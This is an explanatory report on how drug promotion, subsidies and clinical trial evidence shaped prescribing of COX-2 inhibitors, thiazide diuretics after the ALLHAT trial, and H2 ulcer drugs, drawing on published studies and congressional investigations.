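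Kerr, Mant and colleagues (2003), in *Lessons from early large-scale adoption of celecoxib and rofecoxib*, followed this surge in the electronic records of 437 Australian general practitioners. In its first subsidised month, celecoxib was the item these doctors prescribed most often, at 44.8 prescriptions per 1,000 consultations, more than all the older anti-inflammatory drugs combined. The rate then fell for seven months and settled at about 15. Rofecoxib was added to the list in February 2001 and levelled off at about 13.

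Total prescribing of anti-inflammatory drugs settled about 20% above its earlier level, so the new drugs did more than replace the old ones. In each of the three groups of new users that Kerr and colleagues studied, more than half were under 65. Between 37% and 61% had received no prescription for any painkiller in the previous year. Some of them had presumably bought painkillers over the counter, which these records don't include, but their doctors had not recently prescribed them an older painkiller first.

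### Who received them

The drugs could help people at high risk of bleeding most. Dai, Stafford and Alexander (2005), in *National Trends in Cyclooxygenase-2 Inhibitor Use Since Market Release*, checked whether those were the people who got them. They used two national surveys of visits to American doctors' offices and hospital clinics to count the visits at which doctors prescribed either a COX-2 inhibitor or an older anti-inflammatory drug. The COX-2 share of these visits rose from 35% in 1999 to 55% in 2000 and 61% in 2001, and stayed at 61% in 2002.

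They also sorted patients by their risk of stomach and bowel side effects. Treatment guidelines recommended the older drugs for patients at very low risk (31% of the sample) or low risk (42%). Patients at moderate risk (25%) could take either kind, depending on how long they needed treatment, and only those at high risk (2%) were supposed to take a COX-2 inhibitor. If doctors had prescribed the new drugs only to patients at moderate or high risk, and to all of them, the COX-2 share would have been 27%, but the actual share was already higher than that in the first year.

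Patients who could have used an older drug accounted for more than 63% of the growth. The COX-2 share rose from 12% to 35% among very-low-risk patients and from 40% to 66% among low-risk patients. UChicago Medicine says growth was most likely to come from the people least likely to benefit. That is true proportionally, since use almost tripled in the lowest-risk group, but the increase there was 23 percentage points, compared with 26 both among low-risk patients and overall. Doctors did consider risk to some extent, since very-low-risk patients were always less likely than others to get the new drugs, but risk made little difference to how quickly use grew.

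*Accounting for the increase in NSAID expenditure*, an English study, cites research on rheumatology patients whose use of COX-2 inhibitors rose from 18% three months after the drugs' release to 57% at 16 months. Whether these patients were prescribed the drugs was largely unrelated to their estimated risk of stomach trouble.

This is the pattern to expect if promotion drove the growth. A company earns as much from a prescription for a patient unlikely to bleed as from one for a patient at high risk, and a painkiller sold only to the 2% at high risk would have been a minor product. But the surveys did not measure promotion, and doctors who believed that a newer drug must be safer could have produced the same pattern.

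### What the companies spent

Merck spent $161 million on consumer advertising for Vioxx in 2000, the most for any prescription drug that year. CBS News lists the stomach drug Prilosec second, at $108 million. Dowden notes that the Vioxx budget was larger than the advertising budget for Pepsi or Budweiser.

Merck eventually spent more than $300 million advertising Vioxx to consumers and assigned more than 3,000 sales representatives to promote it to doctors. These figures come from *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memorandum by the senior Democrat on a congressional committee that investigated the drug. The memorandum also gives the whole industry's promotional spending for 2003: $5.7 billion on office visits, hospital visits and journal advertising, $3.3 billion on consumer advertising, and $16.3 billion on free samples.

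Merck gave the committee more than 20,000 pages of internal documents. They describe how the company graded doctors on how often they prescribed its products, paid sales representatives cash bonuses for meeting sales goals, and trained the representatives to adjust their pitch to a doctor's personality. The committee received no such documents from Pfizer, so Waxman could not say whether Merck's methods were unusual.

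Television advertising had small measured effects. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Direct-to-consumer drug advertising on television may have led to increased prescribing* summarises a study by David Bradford and colleagues, who matched advertising data to records from 57 primary care practices between 2000 and 2002. They estimated that doubling national Vioxx advertising would have increased monthly visits by osteoarthritis patients by 7.4%, and doubling local advertising by 0.8%. A tenfold increase in local Vioxx ads would have raised Vioxx prescribing by only about 0.5% a month.

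Celebrex ads increased prescribing of Vioxx but not of Celebrex. Ads for either drug may have brought people with sore joints to the doctor, who then chose which drug to prescribe. Bradford and colleagues estimated the effect of adding to an already huge campaign, so their results can't show how many people would have taken the drugs without any advertising. Still, effects this small make it unlikely that television ads were the main reason use of the drugs grew so quickly.

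### Australia and New Zealand

Advertising to the public was not necessary for celecoxib (Celebrex) to spread quickly. Australia bans such advertising for prescription drugs, yet uptake there was at least as fast as in the United States. Australian doctors wrote about one prescription for every 13 people in the first five months the drug was subsidised, while American pharmacies filled about one for every 17 people in its first year.

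Despite the ban, the public still heard about the drugs. Kerr and colleagues mention an extensive campaign to promote celecoxib to consumers through television and newspaper coverage. Two months before the subsidy began, the health minister issued a press release calling the drug a "major breakthrough in arthritis therapy". Years later, Pfizer sponsored a feature on arthritis in the Australian *Reader's Digest*, and half of it promoted COX-2 inhibitors, according to Healthy Skepticism's *Celebrex (celecoxib) from Pfizer* (2007).

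The timing of the surge suggests that the subsidy mattered a great deal. Celecoxib was no longer new in August 2000, but its price to patients had just dropped. Some of the first month's prescriptions probably went to people who had been waiting for the lower price. The subsidy rules also did little to limit the drug to people at risk of bleeding. Like the rules for older anti-inflammatory drugs, they covered chronic arthritis with inflammation, and doctors needed no special approval to prescribe it.

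The subsidy made celecoxib affordable, but it does not explain why so many doctors preferred it to cheaper drugs that relieved pain equally well. Kerr and colleagues describe energetic marketing to doctors at the time, which presented the new drugs as safer. Doctors had reason to welcome that message because they had often heard warnings about stomach bleeding from the older drugs. Dowden adds that some general practitioners believed the new drugs worked better, which the trials did not support.

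New Zealand allowed consumer advertising but did not subsidise Celebrex or Vioxx for arthritis. Companies also promoted the drugs to doctors there. PHARMAC (2004), the agency that decides which medicines the state pays for, complained that Pfizer was still promoting Celebrex aggressively after Merck withdrew Vioxx. Medsafe (2005), the drug regulator, asked manufacturers to continue a voluntary halt to advertising to consumers and professionals.

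Use in New Zealand seems to have stayed low. Grocott and Metcalfe, who both worked for PHARMAC, cite a Pfizer estimate that 11,600 New Zealanders received celecoxib in 2004. They calculated that about 76,000 people would have taken a COX-2 inhibitor in the first subsidised year if uptake had matched Australia's. The 11,600 figure is uncertain, because Pfizer New Zealand also warned that withdrawing its three COX-2 drugs could deny treatment to 60,000 people. The company may have been counting people who might need the drugs as well as those already taking them.

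Comparing the two countries suggests that promotion had much less effect when patients had to pay the full price. The comparison can't show how fast a subsidised COX-2 inhibitor would have spread without promotion to doctors, because companies promoted the drugs to them in both countries.

### Heart attacks and the withdrawal of Vioxx

The first clear sign of danger came from VIGOR, Merck's own trial comparing rofecoxib with naproxen in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck announced the preliminary results in March 2000. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

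In February 2001 an FDA advisory committee concluded that doctors should know about the VIGOR result. The next day, according to Waxman, Merck sent its representatives a bulletin telling them not to bring up VIGOR or the committee. If a doctor asked, they were to reply, "I cannot discuss the study with you." They could instead show a "Cardiovascular Card", which suggested that Vioxx was 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs. The card left out VIGOR and relied on data that the FDA considered unsuitable for judging safety.

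The FDA and Merck did not add the VIGOR heart findings to Vioxx's label until April 2002. Sales still reached $2.5 billion in 2003, and doctors wrote the vast majority of the more than 100 million American prescriptions after the first warning. Sales visits were only part of the reason. The *Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2005), prepared for the committee's hearing, also criticised the FDA for acting slowly, and credited Merck with running and publishing important safety research.

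A second Merck trial, APPROVe, settled the question because it compared rofecoxib with a placebo. It enrolled 2,600 patients to test whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps. Heart attacks, strokes and other serious clots occurred in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 25 on placebo, and the difference appeared only after 18 months. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004. Topol (2004) reported in *Failing the Public Health* that more than 80 million people had taken it by then, and argued that Merck and the FDA could have prevented the disaster by heeding earlier warnings.

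APPROVe found about three extra events for every 400 patients treated for a year. A doctor with 40 patients on Vioxx would have seen roughly one extra heart attack or stroke every three years, among people who sometimes have them anyway, so doctors could not have detected the problem from their own experience. Grocott and Metcalfe cite an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease across the United States. Slower uptake would have exposed fewer people before the trials could reveal the risk.

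The withdrawal of Vioxx at first reduced use of the whole class. In July 2005, Australian pharmacies dispensed 31% as many COX-2 inhibitor prescriptions as in early 2004. But *Actions following adverse drug events* reports that use of another COX-2 inhibitor, lumiracoxib, grew quickly among Australian concession-card holders after its subsidy began in late 2006. It reached about the same level of use as celecoxib before lumiracoxib was withdrawn just over a year later.

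### The patients who gained

Celecoxib did help some people. bpacNZ, which publishes treatment advice for New Zealand clinicians, describes a trial in 514 arthritis patients with a history of stomach or bowel bleeding and a high risk of heart disease. All took aspirin and a stomach-protecting drug. Over 18 months, 5.6% of those on celecoxib bled again, compared with 12.3% of those on naproxen, so about one bleed was prevented for every 15 people given celecoxib instead of naproxen.

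The benefit was much smaller in PRECISION, a trial of about 25,000 arthritis patients. Over an average of 20 months, 1.1% of those on celecoxib had significant stomach or bowel problems or related anaemia, against 1.5% on naproxen and 1.6% on ibuprofen. Doctors would have to give 200 to 250 patients celecoxib instead of one of the other two drugs to prevent one of these events. Celecoxib users had no more heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than the other patients, although most took a fairly low dose, which may have made the drug look safer.

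The rush to prescribe COX-2 inhibitors probably brought a useful drug to some high-risk patients sooner than a slower launch would have. It also brought the drugs to far more people who had little to gain and, with Vioxx, faced a serious risk. Promotion sped up uptake in both groups, and neither the sales campaigns nor Australia's subsidy rules did much to distinguish between them.

Limiting a drug to the patients who benefit from it is harder than refusing to pay for it for anyone. Medsafe kept the remaining COX-2 inhibitors on sale with stronger warnings because they were the best option for some people. Grocott and Metcalfe agreed that some high-risk patients benefited, but calculated that celecoxib would cost NZ$450,000 for each extra year of healthy life in that group, far more than other drugs PHARMAC could buy. They estimated that refusing the subsidy had prevented between 740 and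 4,220 heart attacks in New Zealand. But without the subsidy, patients who had bled while taking older drugs generally had to pay for celecoxib themselves. PHARMAC began to subsidise it, without restrictions, in June 2017.

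## Thiazide diuretics and the ALLHAT trial

High blood pressure (hypertension) raises the risk of stroke, heart attack and heart failure. Thiazide-type diuretics, which doctors have used since the 1950s, lower blood pressure by making the kidneys excrete more salt and water. Trials from the 1960s to the 1980s found that thiazides and beta-blockers greatly reduced strokes. In the 1980s companies introduced calcium channel blockers, ACE inhibitors (which block production of a hormone that narrows blood vessels) and alpha-blockers (which relax the vessel walls). All three new classes lowered blood pressure, but at first no trial had tested whether they prevented strokes or heart attacks.

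Newer blood pressure drugs dominated prescribing in most Western countries through the 1990s. Fretheim (2003), in *Back to thiazide-diuretics for hypertension*, attributes this to marketing and recalls cardiologists praising the new drugs at company-hosted events. Doctors also had a scientific reason to prefer them. Thiazides slightly worsen blood sugar and cholesterol, and the older treatments had prevented fewer heart attacks than expected, so doctors hoped that drugs without those effects would do better. The companies had little incentive to test this because the drugs were already selling well.

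Thiazides and their newer rivals offer the cleanest test of promotion's effect among the medical cases. The drugs treat the same condition, and a doctor can prescribe any of them as a daily pill without special training. Insurers stood to save money if doctors chose thiazides. *We Have Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Mahar and Karvounis, 2008), an advocacy post that relays a New York Times report, gives yearly prices of about $25 for a diuretic, $250 for an ACE inhibitor and $500 for a calcium channel blocker. In 2002, a very large randomised trial compared the drugs directly.

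### The trial

The Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT) was a project of the NHLBI, the government institute that had also paid for the 1982 beta-blocker trial. Estimates of ALLHAT's cost range from $102 million (*A quasi-experimental test of an intervention to increase the use of thiazide-based treatment regimens*) to $130 million (KFF Health News' *Use of Low-Cost Diuretics To Treat High Blood Pressure Did Not Increase*).

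Between 1994 and 1998, 623 North American centres enrolled 42,418 people, a total given in *Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality*. All were at least 55 and had high blood pressure plus another risk factor for heart disease, such as diabetes, smoking or an earlier heart attack. The investigators randomised them to one of four drugs:

- chlorthalidone, a thiazide-type diuretic
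- amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker that Pfizer sold as Norvasc
- lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor
- doxazosin, an alpha-blocker that Pfizer sold as Cardura

The capsules looked identical, so neither patients nor doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. Doctors raised the dose until blood pressure fell below 140/90, and added other drugs if that wasn't enough.

The investigators stopped the doxazosin arm early, in 2000. They reported on the other three in December 2002, in *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients*, after an average follow-up of 4.9 years:

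| | Chlorthalidone | Amlodipine | Lisinopril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15,255 | 9,048 | 9,054 |
| Fatal coronary disease or non-fatal heart attack, the main outcome (six-year rate) | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Heart failure | 7.7% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Stroke | 5.6% | No clear difference | 6.3% |
| All cardiovascular disease combined | 30.9% | No clear difference | 33.3% |

The three drugs had similar results on the main outcome and similar death rates, but the diuretic did better on secondary outcomes. Over six years, about one extra person developed heart failure for every 40 who took amlodipine instead of chlorthalidone, and one extra person had a stroke for about every 140 who took lisinopril instead. The investigators concluded that doctors should prefer thiazide-type diuretics as the first drug. Curt Furberg, who chaired the trial's steering committee, told PharmaVoice that the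 question had been whether the expensive drugs were superior to the generic diuretics. By that standard, similar results on the main outcome were enough to favor the diuretic.

### The dispute over the result

Pink Sheet reported in March 2003 that two of ALLHAT's former investigators were publicly disputing its conclusion. *Forces marshalled to spread word of hypertension study* (Landers, 2004) reported that Michael Weber, editor of the *American Journal of Hypertension*, said the trial's design had favoured the diuretic and the newer drugs might still be better.

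That objection has some merit. Doctors who need a second drug on top of an ACE inhibitor usually add a diuretic, because the two work well together. In ALLHAT the standard second drugs were atenolol (a beta-blocker), clonidine and reserpine, and only about 16% of the lisinopril group were taking an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic after five years. The lisinopril group's systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) ended up 2 mmHg above the chlorthalidone group's, which could account for some of the extra strokes. Those strokes also occurred among black participants, who made up about a third of the total and in whom ACE inhibitors alone are less effective at lowering blood pressure.

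Blood pressure can't explain the heart failure result for amlodipine, because that group's systolic pressure was less than 1 mmHg higher than the diuretic group's. But about 90% of participants had been taking blood pressure drugs and stopped them when they joined the trial. Some of those who stopped a diuretic may have already had mild heart failure that the diuretic was controlling.

A smaller Australian trial then found an ACE inhibitor better than a diuretic, which made the evidence even less clear. So ALLHAT gave strong evidence that the newer drugs were no better than a thiazide at preventing heart attacks, and weaker evidence that they were worse overall. Because thiazides were a tenth or a twentieth of the price, the first finding was enough to justify starting most patients on one.

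### Doxazosin

The doxazosin result was clearer. Patients taking it were almost twice as likely as those on chlorthalidone to need hospital treatment for heart failure. According to Mahar and Karvounis, Pfizer responded by sending its sales representatives scripted replies to reassure doctors that Cardura was safe. In an email that later surfaced in court documents, a sales executive praised colleagues for taking European doctors sightseeing during a conference talk on the findings. In 2004, Furberg accused the company of treating the result as a marketing problem.

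Alpha-blocker use still fell. *Impact of clinical trial results on national trends in alpha-blocker prescribing, 1996-2002* (2004) tracked all drugs in the class through pharmacy records and a survey of about 3,500 doctors' offices. Use rose steadily from 1996 to 1999. Between 1999 and 2002, new prescriptions fell 26%, from 5.15 million to 3.79 million a year, and total dispensed prescriptions fell 22%, from 17.2 million to 13.4 million. Use reported by doctors in the survey fell 54%. Alpha-blockers also treat an enlarged prostate, and ALLHAT gave patients with that condition less reason to stop, which may be why prescriptions in the pharmacy records fell less.

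The study checked whether drug prices, generic entry, promotion or competing drugs could have caused the drop instead. None seemed to have contributed much, although the end of alpha-blocker marketing may have sped up the decline. Generic doxazosin arrived in late 2000, a few months after the trial result. Cheaper copies should, if anything, have increased use, but generic entry also removed Pfizer's reason to promote the drug. Because the trial result and generic entry came in the same year, national totals can't show precisely how much of the fall each caused.

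The trial result probably caused most of the decline, since use began to fall so soon after it appeared. But the decline was modest for a drug that had done so badly against a cheaper one.

### Prescribing before and after 2002

American guidelines favoured the older drugs long before ALLHAT. The Joint National Committee (JNC), which NHLBI convenes to write the guidelines, recommended diuretics and beta-blockers as first treatments in its fifth report. Doctors still prescribed the newer drugs more often, according to research described in *Changing physician practice a challenge* (2003). The sixth report kept the recommendation.

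A cheaper effort in Canada did somewhat better. In 1995 the Therapeutics Initiative, an independent group at the University of British Columbia, mailed two letters on first-line treatment to every prescribing doctor in the province. *First-Line First?*, a study of older patients there, found that the share starting on a thiazide rose at about that time, then stayed near 30% despite further evidence in favour of the drugs.

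American use of diuretics rose quickly after ALLHAT. Ma, Lee and Stafford (2006), in *Changes in antihypertensive prescribing during US outpatient visits for uncomplicated hypertension*, found that doctors prescribed a diuretic at 39% of these visits through 2001 and 53% in 2003. According to *National guidelines and clinical evidence only modestly influence prescribing of antihypertensive agents*, diuretics overtook calcium channel blockers that year. The JNC's seventh report (JNC 7) came out in spring 2003 and recommended thiazides for most patients. The trial and the guideline reinforced each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

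According to figures relayed by Mahar and Karvounis, the share of hypertension patients on a diuretic rose from 30–35% before the ALLHAT results to about 40% a year later, then levelled off. Furberg had thought the results should more than double diuretic use.

*Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010* (Kent, Shimbo and colleagues, 2014) covers 32,142 people aged 65 or over who were starting drug treatment. A thiazide was part of the first treatment for 19.2% in 2007 and 17.9% in 2010, so thiazide use was clearly no longer growing. Earlier studies had found that 5–10% more patients started on a thiazide after ALLHAT and JNC 7. The Medicare patients were older than those in the earlier studies, with a mean age of 77, so their lower rate of thiazide use doesn't prove that the earlier gain had disappeared.

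### The dissemination project

NHLBI put about $4 million into a campaign to promote the result, modelled on drug company sales forces, with ALLHAT investigators as the representatives. Furberg told Landers that researchers usually publish a trial, assume doctors will read it and move on to the next project. "And that doesn't work," Furberg said. The institute also planned to produce brochures and public service announcements, and to approach the committees that decide which drugs insurers cover.

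Some specialists objected. Edward Frohlich of the Ochsner Medical Foundation applauded the effort but questioned whether the money should come from a research budget. Weber thought the effort would draw the institute into an economic and political fight and weaken its scientific standing.

*Impact of the ALLHAT/JNC7 Dissemination Project on Thiazide-Type Diuretic Use* (Stafford, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2010) evaluated the talks. Over three years, 147 investigator-educators reached 18,524 physicians at 1,698 venues, an average of about 11 physicians per venue and about four talks a year per educator. The project's entire budget was less than half of Norvasc's average daily worldwide sales in 2002.

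Stafford and colleagues compared counties before the project, in 2004, and after it, in 2007. In pharmacy records, thiazide prescribing grew 8.7% in counties with project activities and 3.9% in counties without. In a separate survey of doctors, they looked at the share of hypertension visits at which the doctor recorded a thiazide:

| Project activity in the county | Change in share of visits, 2004 to 2007 |
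|---|---|
| Highest | Up 8.6 points (37.9% to 46.5%) |
| Moderate | Up 2 points |
| Low | Down 2 points |
| None | Up 2 points |

Nationally, thiazide use did not rise between 2004 and 2008. The growth in both groups of counties could be consistent with this if more people were getting treatment of every kind, because pharmacy counts rise with the number of patients even when the share taking a thiazide does not.

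A comparison of counties is weak evidence that the talks caused the difference, because nobody chose the counties at random. Educators needed willing hosts, and probably found them most easily near hospitals that had taken part in ALLHAT or where doctors were already interested, so prescribing there might have shifted without the talks. Local insurers could also have changed which drugs they covered during those three years.

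The survey results also give reason to doubt that the talks increased thiazide use. If the talks had done so, use should have risen more with each step up in activity, but it rose no more in counties with moderate activity than in counties with none. Another reason for doubt is that the evaluators included Furberg and other leaders of the trial. However, county averages include many doctors who never attended a talk, which would dilute any real effect. Stafford and colleagues call the effect small and consistent with the small amount of outreach.

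Jerry Avorn, who invented academic detailing, had another explanation for the small effect. In academic detailing, trained clinicians with no drug company ties visit prescribers. I.M. Matters' *Education effort increased thiazide use* (2010) reports that Avorn praised the ALLHAT effort but said it was not academic detailing. The ALLHAT educators gave group presentations, whereas a sales representative usually meets one doctor at a time. Avorn thought the group format was probably a major reason the effect was small.

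A randomised trial from 1995 had already compared individual visits with small-group sessions as ways to encourage doctors to prescribe a diuretic or beta-blocker to patients newly treated for hypertension. Soumerai's *RCT to Reduce Prescribing Errors in Hypertension* describes how nine medical practices in a New England health plan received individual visits, group sessions or only mailed guidelines. In the first year, the share of these patients who received either drug rose 12.5 percentage points with individual visits, 13.2 with group sessions and 6.2 with mailed guidelines alone.

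Group sessions did at least as well as individual visits at first, even though only about 55% of clinicians attended them, while more than 80% of full-time doctors received an individual visit. In the second year the gains over baseline were 14.7, 11.3 and 10.1 points. Individual visits may have had a more lasting effect, but the differences could be due to chance.

This trial is evidence that a group format can work. But its sessions were small, with seven or eight clinicians discussing their own cases, and a lecture to a larger audience might achieve less. Neither format tested persuaded doctors to switch patients who were already taking another drug. If the ALLHAT talks had the same limitation, they could have influenced only new prescriptions, and total use would have changed slowly however good the speakers were.

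### Why the shift was small

According to KFF Health News, Furberg blamed the drug industry, which had "ganged up and attacked" the trial. There is good evidence that Pfizer tried to reduce the trial's impact. It said in a press release that Norvasc was comparable to the diuretic for heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease, and declared "ALL HATs off" to the drug in a journal advertisement. Neither mentioned the 38% higher risk of heart failure with Norvasc. Norvasc sales rose from $3.8 billion in 2002 to $4.9 billion in 2006. No company had a similar reason to promote chlorthalidone.

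But nobody measured how many prescriptions this campaign redirected, and promotion alone doesn't easily explain the later popularity of ACE inhibitors. Generic lisinopril had reached American pharmacies by the time ALLHAT's main results appeared, so its original sellers had little reason to keep promoting it. Yet ACE inhibitors were still the most common first treatment in Kent and colleagues' data, at 31.3% of patients in 2010. Doctors may have kept habits formed while the drugs were under patent, or simply preferred them. Falling prices also weakened the case for switching to a thiazide, since by 2008 American chain stores were selling a range of generic blood pressure drugs for $4 a month.

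Doctors' doubts about thiazides predate ALLHAT. Before its 1995 trial, Soumerai's team held a focus group with eight physicians, who believed that older drugs controlled blood pressure less well and caused more impotence, lethargy and depression. They also worried about how to explain to patients a return to drugs that had been stopped earlier. ALLHAT should have eased the fear of side effects. After five years, about 80% of the chlorthalidone group were still taking a diuretic. About 80% of the amlodipine group were still taking a calcium channel blocker, and 73% of the lisinopril group were still taking an ACE inhibitor.

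Diabetes was a more serious concern. Among ALLHAT participants without diabetes at the start, 11.6% of those on chlorthalidone had blood sugar in the diabetic range after four years, compared with 9.8% on amlodipine and 8.1% on lisinopril. The chlorthalidone group did not have more heart attacks during the trial. But diabetes causes damage over decades, so a doctor treating a 55-year-old could reasonably worry about what would happen after the five-year trial. Thiazides can also lower potassium, so patients need blood tests, and Weber argued that the tests and extra visits offset some of the savings.

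In each year of Kent and colleagues' study, about half of the patients had diabetes, coronary disease, kidney disease, heart failure or an earlier stroke, which can be medical reasons to prescribe a different class of drug. Even doctors who followed JNC 7 exactly would have started far fewer than 100% of patients on a thiazide alone.

Combination treatment complicates the question further. About 40% of ALLHAT participants needed an additional drug by the fifth year. Ma and colleagues found that by 2004 doctors prescribed more than one class at 60% of the visits where they prescribed any blood pressure drug. MDedge reports that use of two-drug pills nearly tripled after JNC 7. Many of these pills contain a thiazide with either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker (ARB), a newer class that acts on the same hormone as ACE inhibitors. ARB prescribing rose from 1% of visits in 1995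 to 23% in 2004.

Companies held patents on some of the combinations, such as Novartis's Diovan HCT, and promoted them. This promoted thiazides too, but only as an ingredient in much more expensive pills. A study that counts these pills as thiazide use can show uptake growing even if it brought none of the savings expected after ALLHAT.

We can't tell how much each of these causes contributed to the shortfall. Promotion probably slowed the change, and heavy advertising of calcium channel blockers in the 1990s had helped form the prescribing habits that ALLHAT had to change. Yet thiazide use rose within a year of the trial, while Norvasc was still under patent and Pfizer was promoting it heavily. The rise then stopped as specialists kept disagreeing and the alternatives became cheap.

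### What guidelines recommend now

Guideline panels have since moved away from recommending thiazides first. Kent and colleagues note that later trials and a pooled analysis found no substantial differences between thiazides, calcium channel blockers, ACE inhibitors and ARBs. The panel originally appointed to write JNC 8 published its own guideline in 2014, which let doctors start most patients on any of the four. It recommended a thiazide or calcium channel blocker for black patients, and an ACE inhibitor or ARB for people with chronic kidney disease.

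In their 2025 guideline on high blood pressure, the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology also list all four classes as first choices. For patients at 140/90 or above, they recommend starting two drugs from different classes at once, preferably in one pill. So if few patients start on a thiazide alone, that no longer shows that doctors are ignoring the evidence. It was a fair sign of underuse in 2003, when JNC 7 recommended thiazides first and the main alternatives cost 10 to 20 times as much.

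## What sales visits and payments change

Pfizer kept promoting Norvasc after ALLHAT, but nobody measured how many prescriptions the promotion brought in. For some other drugs, researchers have records of both promotion and prescribing, by month or by doctor, and can estimate how much of the growth in a drug's prescriptions came from promotion. The estimated effect is large in national sales data, but in the best data on individual doctors, one more sales visit appears to change prescribing little.

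### Ulcer drugs, 1977 to 1993

*Do Pharmaceutical Sales Respond to Scientific Evidence?* (Azoulay, 2002) compared the effects of promotion and published trials on sales of H2 blockers, which heal ulcers by reducing stomach acid and spared many patients surgery. SmithKline launched the first one, Tagamet, in the United States in 1977. Glaxo followed with Zantac in 1983, Merck with Pepcid in 1986 and Eli Lilly with Axid in 1988. Zantac took a quarter of the market within a year and later overtook Tagamet. Zantac had fewer interactions with other drugs, and patients took it twice a day, whereas Tagamet at first required four daily doses. No generic versions appeared during the study period, which ended in May 1993.

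Azoulay measured detailing in minutes. Representatives spent an average of about 94,000 minutes a month promoting Tagamet to doctors and 133,000 promoting Zantac. Azoulay added each month's minutes to a running total that shrank by 5% a month, because the effect of a visit wears off.

To measure the evidence, Azoulay collected 483 randomised trials of the four drugs from 16 leading journals. A trial scored +1 if it significantly favoured the drug, −1 if it went against the drug, and 0 if it found no clear difference. Azoulay then multiplied each score by the number of later papers citing the trial, so that influential trials counted for more. He totalled head-to-head trials between H2 blockers separately from trials against a placebo or another kind of drug.

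The demand model covers everyone who might take an H2 blocker, which Azoulay set at 2.7% of the US population. For each month, it divides the share of this group taking a particular drug by the share taking none of the four. It then estimates how this ratio changed with promotion, trial results, price, dosing, drug interactions, approved uses and time on the market.

Companies may promote a drug more when it is already selling well, so Azoulay used only the changes in promotion that were predictable from outside factors, such as how heavily the same company was promoting its other products.

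The results are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in promotion or evidence. The table shows the effect of a 10% change:

| Change in use after a 10% increase in | Tagamet | Zantac | Pepcid | Axid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated detailing | +9.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +10.1% |
| Accumulated journal advertising | +4.5% | +6.3% | +3.6% | +1.7% |
| Trials against a placebo or another kind of drug | +2.9% | +0.7% | +0.3% | +0.1% |
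| Head-to-head trials | −3.2% | +4.6% | +1.5% | −0.7% |

Sales visits (detailing) affected sales more than trials did. Tagamet did badly in head-to-head trials, so more of these trials reduced its sales, while Zantac gained from them. The table does not show which was the better use of money, because a company can add 10% more sales visits much faster than researchers can add 10% more trial evidence.

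The two effects are also hard to separate, because sales visits (detailing) and trials accumulated almost in step. The correlation between accumulated detailing and trials comparing the drug with a placebo or another kind of drug was 0.95 for Tagamet and 0.91 for Zantac, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Azoulay added trials to the simplest version of the model, the estimated effect of detailing fell by about a sixth. A study that ignores trials therefore attributes some of the effect of the evidence to detailing.

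Correcting for companies' reactions to sales reduced the detailing estimate again, by more than a quarter. But the outside factors used for the correction failed a standard statistical check, so some of them may have been related to sales in other ways. The ranking of promotion above evidence is plausible, but the exact figures are uncertain.

### When a company owns the evidence

A good trial can increase a drug's sales in two ways. Doctors read it and prescribe the drug more, and the company may pay for more visits and advertising because it has something new to tell them. A trial of an old generic drug has only the first effect, unless someone else pays to spread the result.

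Azoulay estimated this indirect effect by checking how promotion changed after a year of new trial results. After favourable trials against a placebo or another kind of drug, companies increased both sales visits and journal advertising. For Tagamet, the direct elasticity of demand to these trials was 0.28, and the extra promotion added 0.07, about a fifth of the total of 0.35.

After a good result in a head-to-head trial, however, companies did slightly less detailing, perhaps because a well-known win over a rival already advertised the drug. For Zantac, the reduced detailing lowered the elasticity of use to head-to-head trials from 0.40 to 0.38. Adding Zantac's smaller response to the other trials brings the total to about 0.47. Azoulay's overall range for the two leading drugs is 0.3 to 0.5, so a 10% increase in favourable evidence raised their use by 3% to 5%.

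Having a company behind the evidence therefore helped, but most of the measured effect did not depend on extra promotion. This is fairly encouraging for unpromoted treatments, though it may overstate their prospects because all four drugs had large sales forces throughout. Doctors may have noticed a new Zantac trial partly because a sales representative had been telling them about Zantac for years.

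Companies also helped produce the evidence. Azoulay checked the funding of 21 of the trials. Eight papers did not report it, and all the others had some industry support, from free tablets to full funding.

### Teaching hospitals that restricted sales visits

Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals restricted sales visits to limit doctors' conflicts of interest. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) used the new rules as a natural experiment. It compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals, in five states, with 24,593 similar doctors not subject to such rules. It covered more than 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes.

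The hospitals introduced their rules at different times. For each hospital, the researchers measured how prescribing changed after the rules began, then subtracted the change among the comparison doctors. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new guideline or a national advertising campaign.

NIMH's *Prescribing Patterns Change Following Direct Marketing Restrictions* reports that the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class before the restrictions. The restrictions reduced that share by 1.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), a relative fall of 8.7%. The average unpromoted drug gained 0.84 points from a starting share of 14.2%. Promoted drugs lost share in six of the eight classes, with no clear change for diabetes drugs or antipsychotics. The result held with or without drugs that became available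 as generics during the study.

Prescribing changed more often at hospitals with stricter rules. It changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had ways to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight with weaker policies. This pattern makes it more likely that the restrictions themselves changed prescribing. The effect of the ALLHAT talks, by contrast, did not increase steadily with the amount of activity.

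But the hospitals chose their own policies. A hospital that was strict with sales representatives may also have encouraged generics in other ways, such as through its prescribing software, and the estimated effect of the visit rules would then include the effect of those other measures. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a 2026 review, describes the study as showing a direct causal link, but this design cannot establish one.

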